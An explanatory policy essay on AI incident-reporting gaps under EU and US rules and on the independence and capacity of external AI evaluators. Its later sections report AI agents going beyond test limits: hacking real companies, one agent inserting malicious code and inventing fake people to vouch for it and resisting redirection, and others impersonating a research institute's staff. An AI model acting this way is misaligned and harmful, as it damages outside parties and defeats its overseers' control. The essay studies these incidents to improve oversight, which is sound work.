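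### What US state laws leave out

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois place their reporting duties on developers. Under California's SB 53, for example, a bank in San Francisco has no duty to tell the developer or the state that its loan assistant has gone wrong. The bank could volunteer a report, because California must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But a biased loan assistant wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, which the law defines mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Fair-lending law would still apply to the bank, but it wouldn't help the developer find the fault.

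### A faulty loan assistant

An invented case shows how the EU duties fit together. A software firm builds a loan assistant on a frontier developer's model and sells it to a bank. On Monday 7 February 2028 the developer updates the model. The assistant then starts recommending refusal more often for applicants from several mostly ethnic-minority neighbourhoods, and the refusal rate there rises from 20% to 26%. The bank receives 2,000 applications a month from these neighbourhoods, so it turns down about 120 more people monthly.

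Complaints arrive, and on Thursday 9 March the bank's analysts confirm the pattern. The bank stops using the assistant, and on Friday it informs the software firm and the national authority. The software firm has until 25 March to file its own report, or only two days if the same fault is harming people in at least three EU countries.

The European Commission's draft lists a nearly identical case as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. It limits reports to breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", but doesn't give a number. The bank's 120 extra refusals a month probably qualify, though a single unfair refusal probably wouldn't.

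| Organisation | Records it holds | What it doesn't know | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Applications, recommendations, final decisions, complaints | What changed in the assistant or the model | Software firm, then the authority |
| Software firm | Its own code, the instructions it gives the model, dates of its updates | Who got a loan; why the model changed | National authority |
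| Model developer | Training and test records; recent requests and answers | That the requests came from loan applicants, and that some were treated unfairly | The AI Office, if it learns of a serious incident and its model carries systemic risk |

The software firm finds that its own code hasn't changed since January and suspects the model. None of the duties described so far requires it to tell the developer, and it may prefer not to, for example because its contract with the bank forbids sharing customer information. If it doesn't, the developer has nothing to investigate or report, and the faulty model keeps running in other companies' products.

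The authorities might still make the connection. National authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission immediately, but its AI Office can trace the fault to the developer only if the report names the underlying model. This would be simpler if the developer had also sold the loan assistant because, according to A&O Shearman, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose supplier also developed the model.

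The logs may be gone by then. The Act requires the bank and the software firm to keep only the logs they control. If the full requests and answers exist only on the developer's servers, neither company has to keep them. If the developer deletes requests after 30 days, the records from 7 February would be deleted on 8 March, the day before the bank confirmed the problem.

If the assistant had instead crashed and stopped the bank from lending for two days, the bank might have had to tell its financial regulator under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. The Commission's draft says the AI Act requires such firms to report only breaches of fundamental rights. (The Act ties this exemption to the supplier's other reporting duties, so it is a better fit for a bank that built its own assistant than for one that bought it.) Two faults in the same model could therefore be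 reported to two different regulators, each of which would learn of only one.

### Why small deployers need somebody to pool their reports

A smaller bank might never have noticed the bias. If it receives 100 applications a month from the affected neighbourhoods, it would normally refuse about 20, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

The fault raises this to about 26 refusals, only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Even without the fault, the bank would see 26 or more refusals in about 9% of months.

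Forty such banks together receive 4,000 applications and would normally refuse 800, with a standard deviation of about 25. The fault adds 240 refusals, more than nine standard deviations, which is far too many to be chance. This assumes that the banks have similar applicants and that one decision doesn't affect another. A developer or an authority could detect the fault from the combined figures, but only if the banks reported them before they were sure anything was wrong. The Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't require that.

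### Contract terms

Contracts can fill some of these gaps sooner than new laws. From December 2027, Article 25 will require the supplier of a high-risk system and the developer of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. Several terms would have helped in the bank's case:

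- The developer announces model updates in advance and keeps the old version available for 60 days, so that the software firm can compare the two.
- Each company passes on a suspected incident within 24 hours, both to its supplier and to its affected customers.
- A company that receives an incident notice stops deleting the relevant logs.
- Confidentiality clauses don't prevent anyone from reporting a fault to the developer or to an authority.

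Lawyers summarising the US federal guidance in National Law Review recommend checking contracts with model developers for similar terms on notice, cooperation and confidentiality, and for indemnities, which make one party pay for the other's losses. An indemnity can discourage a company from giving the required notice, because the first company to admit a fault may also be admitting that it owes money. The parties could agree that an early notice is not an admission of liability.

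Weak bargaining power is the main obstacle. A small software firm usually has to accept a frontier developer's standard terms, and the bank often has no contract with the developer. An official contract template would give small customers something to cite in negotiations, but a developer could still reject it.

### Report forms and inbound channels

The bank's report helps the developer only if it contains the right details. Sidhu and colleagues compared several proposed forms and found that they require different information. The Commission's template identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial number and its software version. Forty banks with assistants from ten software firms would report ten different products, even if all ten ran on the same model, so the form should also include the underlying model and its version. The template focuses on harm to users, but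 the assistant's users were the bank's staff, not the refused applicants. An OECD form covers a wider range of affected people.

A first report should also let the bank leave the cause open, because the bank can't tell at first whether somebody manipulated its assistant or the model got worse. The bank should leave out applicants' names and finances, since the developer can start investigating with only the model version, the dates and a description of the pattern.

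Someone at the developer then has to read the report. The federal guidance lists channels for receiving reports among the preparations a developer should make, and signatories of the EU's Code could have their documentation contact take incident reports too. A large developer should be able to handle the workload. If business customers sent 1,000 reports a month and each took half an hour to sort, the work would occupy about three full-time employees.

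### Harm to organisations that were never customers

Contracts don't help an organisation that has no relationship with the developer. Hugging Face wasn't testing OpenAI's agents when they broke in, and the Australian government hadn't given one permission to enter its Medicare portal. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, argues that the US federal guidance leaves such victims exposed. About half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, according to the article, but the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

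The article also objects that the guidance's monitoring advice covers the model, its software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in other people's systems. Records of these belong to the victim and are harder for the agent to falsify. (Mitiga presumably stands to gain if companies spend more on this kind of monitoring.)

Practice 8.1 of the guidance and the steps around it recommend that developers notify affected parties and share evidence with them. These steps could protect victims even though the guidance is not addressed to them, so the main criticism, that it doesn't cover victims, is overstated. But the practice is voluntary, and late notice is much less useful.

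Victims can lose the evidence of a breach if they learn of it late. According to the article, companies typically keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 84 days, which would have left six days to save the records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Unless those companies already knew, their logs of the breach could have been deleted a month earlier. Keeping access logs for a year would cost more but would cover all the delays known so far.

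Victims can make themselves easier to reach, for instance by publishing a security contact on their website. This helps keep notices from ending up in a public mailbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia. A response plan should also cover break-ins caused by a technology vendor's own testing, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes this in a self-assessment for companies.

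People who suffer harm have somewhat different options. The A&O Shearman lawyers note that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, which might help the refused loan applicants once the high-risk rules apply. A company such as Hugging Face isn't a consumer, so it would have to sue on its own or rely on a public authority.

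## What do the rules demand of external evaluators, and can evaluators meet the demand?

AI agents broke into companies in 2026, several of them during a safety test that an outside evaluator was running. Developers use such evaluators to catch dangers that their own staff miss, and new laws and agreements will make them do so more often. Most of these laws and agreements contain few criteria for who is fit to do the work.

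### Where the work comes from

The EU's Code of Practice already creates work for external evaluators and sets requirements for their expertise, information security and independence. But no public body licenses them, so the developer is the first to judge whether an evaluator qualifies.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Such an audit normally checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so the auditor needs people who can read internal records and question managers, as well as people who can provoke a model into misbehaving.

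Six companies signed the White House Accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. That phrase sets no qualifications for the evaluator, so a company could choose a respected specialist or a consultancy it has worked with for years.

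Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who may check AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, after considering their staff's qualifications and their independence from the industry. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405, as introduced, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. A registry makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor can detect a deceptive model.

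### Are there enough evaluators?

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on independent verification. He told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A rough calculation suggests that this could be enough for ordinary tests of models. If each of the six Accord companies releases four major models a year, and an outside team tests each model for each of the four risks named in the Code, that makes 96 tests a year. At 20 business days each, they would take 1,920 working days, or about a year's work for nine full-time teams.

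Evaluators' work arrives unevenly because developers may launch models within days of one another, and only some organisations can test for biological risks. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, but received four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. The AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice.

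Training more evaluators wouldn't solve this, because developers set the schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Code's 20 days are a step in that direction, but only for developers that follow it.

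Evaluators also lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without an equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use, an auditor in Illinois in 2028 may have little to apply except the developer's own framework.

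Existing tests still provide some evidence about how models behave. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. He also said that results are hard to generalise beyond a particular test's settings.

### Six people in a frontier laboratory

Embedded assessments occupy staff for months. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects such a team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

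The comparison with banks is less damaging to METR than Krell suggests. In 2012 the US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, or about one for every 4,000 of the bank's roughly 260,000 employees. If a frontier laboratory employs 5,000 people (a round figure for illustration), six evaluators would be one for about every 830 employees. The larger team at JPMorgan also failed to prevent trades in London that lost the bank more than $6 billion that year.

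However, the number of employees is a poor measure of the work, because AI agents produce so many of the records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. Six people who each read 50 runs a day would need 470 working days to get through them all, or about two years. Suppose instead that they read 3,000 runs at random, which would take two weeks, and that the break-ins appeared in only three runs. Their chance of seeing at least one would be

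1 − (1 − 3,000/141,000)^3 ≈ 6%.

An embedded team therefore has to leave much of the searching to AI tools. Doubling the team to 12 would help less than a tool that reliably picks out the few runs worth reading.

METR can't simply assign more staff to the team when its workload grows. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the six evaluators' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, which matters because METR also assesses OpenAI.

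### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

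Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools in companies. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict. On the day of the announcement, 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that embedded evaluators:

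- are not owned or governed by a frontier AI company
- have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess
- take no payment that depends on their findings
- have protection against retaliation, including confidence that their funding will survive an unflattering report.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition, although unlike a small nonprofit, it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Even if Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The stronger conflict of interest is probably that Accenture sells Claude to its clients, and telling the public that Claude is dangerous could hurt those sales.

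In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite a precedent from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also cites research which finds that such incentives bias audits in management's favour even when nobody commits fraud.

METR takes no payment from developers and is funded by donations, but this removes only part of its dependence on them. It accepts free use of their models, and METR (2026) estimated that it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. METR has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre with some AI company employees, and that some of its staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at the companies.

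METR's record suggests that an evaluator with such ties can still reach unwelcome conclusions. As Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing, METR reported that the company was improving some of its models' abilities around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its public risk report understated the acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that this work was separate from the embedded assessment. One critical report doesn't prove that METR never softens its other reports, but it is better evidence of independence than a promise.

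Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent scrutiny.

All these evaluators also need the developer to choose them, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* consider a threat to independence. A pooled fund could solve both problems if it also appointed the evaluators. Each developer would pay a fee, and an outside body would assign a qualified team and replace it every few years. The developer could object to a team with a conflict of interest but not to one with a reputation for harsh reports. The fund's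 managers would also need to be independent, because an industry association that appointed the evaluators would have the same conflict of interest as its members.

### Equity and later jobs

A strict ban on equity would exclude some of the best candidates. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies, and usually can't sell their shares until some time after they leave. An evaluator could assign such people to other companies' models until they have sold their shares. The field is so small that an evaluator that hired only people with no ties to the industry would have little expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers at some point.

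An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year also has a reason to assess it leniently now. In its letter, the Forum asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest but doesn't mention a cooling-off period. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they recently supervised. The same wait would be reasonable for the people who write an assessment's conclusions, but applying it to every junior tester would make recruitment harder, since frontier developers are among the few other employers who want those skills.

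### Do the costs favour large consultancies?

Some of an evaluator's costs hardly depend on its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that secure premises, staff vetting and liability insurance cost $1 million a year. A nonprofit with a $5 million budget would spend 20% of it on them, while a consultancy with a $200 million evaluation business would spend 0.5%. A university group with a $450,000 grant couldn't afford them.

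Evaluators can reduce their security costs by working inside the developer's offices. METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware in Anthropic's offices, so METR doesn't have to build its own secure computer system to hold an unreleased model. Insurance is harder to share. If an agent damaged a third party's computers during testing, the evaluator could face a large claim, and Accenture could absorb a loss that would bankrupt SecureBio. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a price.

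Demanding security and insurance requirements for auditors could leave the market to large consultancies with plenty of staff but less specialist knowledge. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. A shared secure facility, with group insurance for its users, would let them do this without each paying the full cost. Lawmakers could also match the requirements to the task, because a team that tests a released model through a customer account has no valuable secrets to protect.

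### Tests that harmed outsiders

Evaluators can cause the incidents they are trying to prevent. The clearest example is Irregular, a startup that runs hacking tests for several developers. A misconfigured test environment let Anthropic's models reach three real organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during a test at Irregular. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. According to the Associated Press, Irregular was also running the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. A contractor's mistake can therefore lead even a careful developer's models to harm outsiders, and can affect several developers if they use the same contractor.

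Government testers can lose control of their tests as well. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

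The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 actions beyond the test's limits, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. Two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), so the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). These percentages are a weak basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026). The institute later admitted that it had not been watching the agents in real time. Euro.cz's *AI agenti si vytvořili falešné identity* reports that the institute plans to restrict internet access, monitor future tests continuously and reconsider how it prepares them.

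The third case involved two small organisations. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research institute Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist, tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognised it and twice returned to the real one. Nobody was harmed (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). Both organisations published reports on the same day in November, and Trajectory's described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave.

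### Epoch's three standards

In response, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the evaluation industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. The table applies them to the three cases.

| Tests | Consent | Monitoring | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's hacking tests | The companies that the models reached had not agreed | Anthropic found its three cases only in a later review | Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs a week apart; Google confirmed its own after a newspaper asked |
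| UK AISI, July | The people whom the agents targeted had not agreed | None in real time | Public account by 4 August |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Epoch called for prior consent afterwards | Gap during a manager's absence | Both organisations published full reports |

Monitoring is probably the most useful of the three, if the person watching can also stop the test. Anthropic found Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from its attack in the UK exercise, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. An evaluator that only warns such an agent can't count on it to stop.

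Requiring consent would have helped less, because an evaluator can ask permission only from organisations it expects its agents to contact, such as the owner of a website that appears in the task. Irregular's clients did not mean their models to contact any real company, so there was nobody to ask. UK AISI's agents could reach the whole internet, and nobody can get consent from everyone on it. A fourth standard would deal with these cases better by requiring someone other than the person who built the environment to check, before each test, that the agents can reach only what the evaluator intends.

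### Who reports a contractor's accident?

In the EU and California, the legal duty to report a serious incident falls on the model's developer, even when a contractor runs the test. A contractor that isn't itself a developer has no separate duty under the AI Act's rules for models or under SB 53. The US federal guidance from October covers evaluators but is voluntary. Neely writes that no regulator required either Trajectory or Epoch to publish anything.

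This division works only if the contractor tells the developer, because the Code's deadlines don't start until the developer knows that its model was involved. If the evaluator tests a released model through an ordinary account, the developer may not know that a test took place. A contract could require the evaluator to notify the developer and the victim within 24 hours. For tests without a contract, only the law could require the evaluator to notify them.

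A contractor with several clients may also be the only party that can notice a fault common to their tests. Irregular worked for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a problem in one client's test was a reason to check the others' immediately. Confidentiality clauses can hinder an evaluator from warning its other clients. Developers should agree in advance to allow such warnings about faults in the test environment, since an evaluator can give them without revealing anything about the model.

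Neely is more optimistic about voluntary reporting. He compares the two reports to the work of Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers long before governments regulated ships, and argues that each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. That pressure depends on the victim noticing the intrusion and being able to explain it in public. Epoch studies AI and was unusually well placed to do both, but a small company that finds a strange entry in its server logs may never learn whose agent left it.

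### Researchers who test without an invitation

Some researchers don't wait for a developer to choose them. They test a released model as ordinary customers, and they often have to break its terms of service to do so, because the terms forbid getting round the safeguards. A developer could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour for researchers would protect them from both, as long as they acted in good faith. (The proposed safe harbour for near-miss reports is a separate idea, which would protect developers from the authorities.)

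In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop where many speakers supported such protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a talk there by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind on one kind of work it could cover, attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. A developer might prefer that nobody looked for such a flaw, even though people whose information is in the data would want to know about it.

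The case for a safe harbour has become stronger since developers began choosing embedded evaluators. An invited evaluator sees far more than an outsider, but has a relationship with the developer to protect. An outsider can publish a result that an invited evaluator might describe more gently, and can examine subjects that no developer has thought to commission.

Developers can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. When an account asks a model for help with a pathogen a hundred times, the company can't tell from the requests alone whether the user is a scientist or a terrorist, and waiting to find out could be dangerous. Researchers could register their accounts and topics beforehand, but registering with the developer would again let it choose its critics. A university or a government institute could keep the register instead. Developers may also worry about researchers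 publishing working jailbreaks and about the privacy of other customers.

The EU's Code already contains a limited safe harbour meant to address these concerns. Under Measure 3.5, developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter, but Meta has not.

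The promise appears in a passage about evaluators who get free access from the developer after release, under criteria the developer publishes. Researchers who were accepted can rely on it, but those who never applied or were turned down have a much weaker claim.

Protection in the United States is patchier. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a model gives biased medical advice might not count as security research. Companies have offered some protection through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it promised not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. But the programme excluded jailbreaks, so the promise didn't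 cover the tests most relevant to systemic risk.

No developer can give permission on behalf of anyone else. If a researcher's agent accesses someone else's website, as Trajectory's did, the model developer's promise doesn't prevent the website's owner from suing. A safe harbour should therefore require researchers to keep the agents they test off other people's systems unless the owners have already consented.
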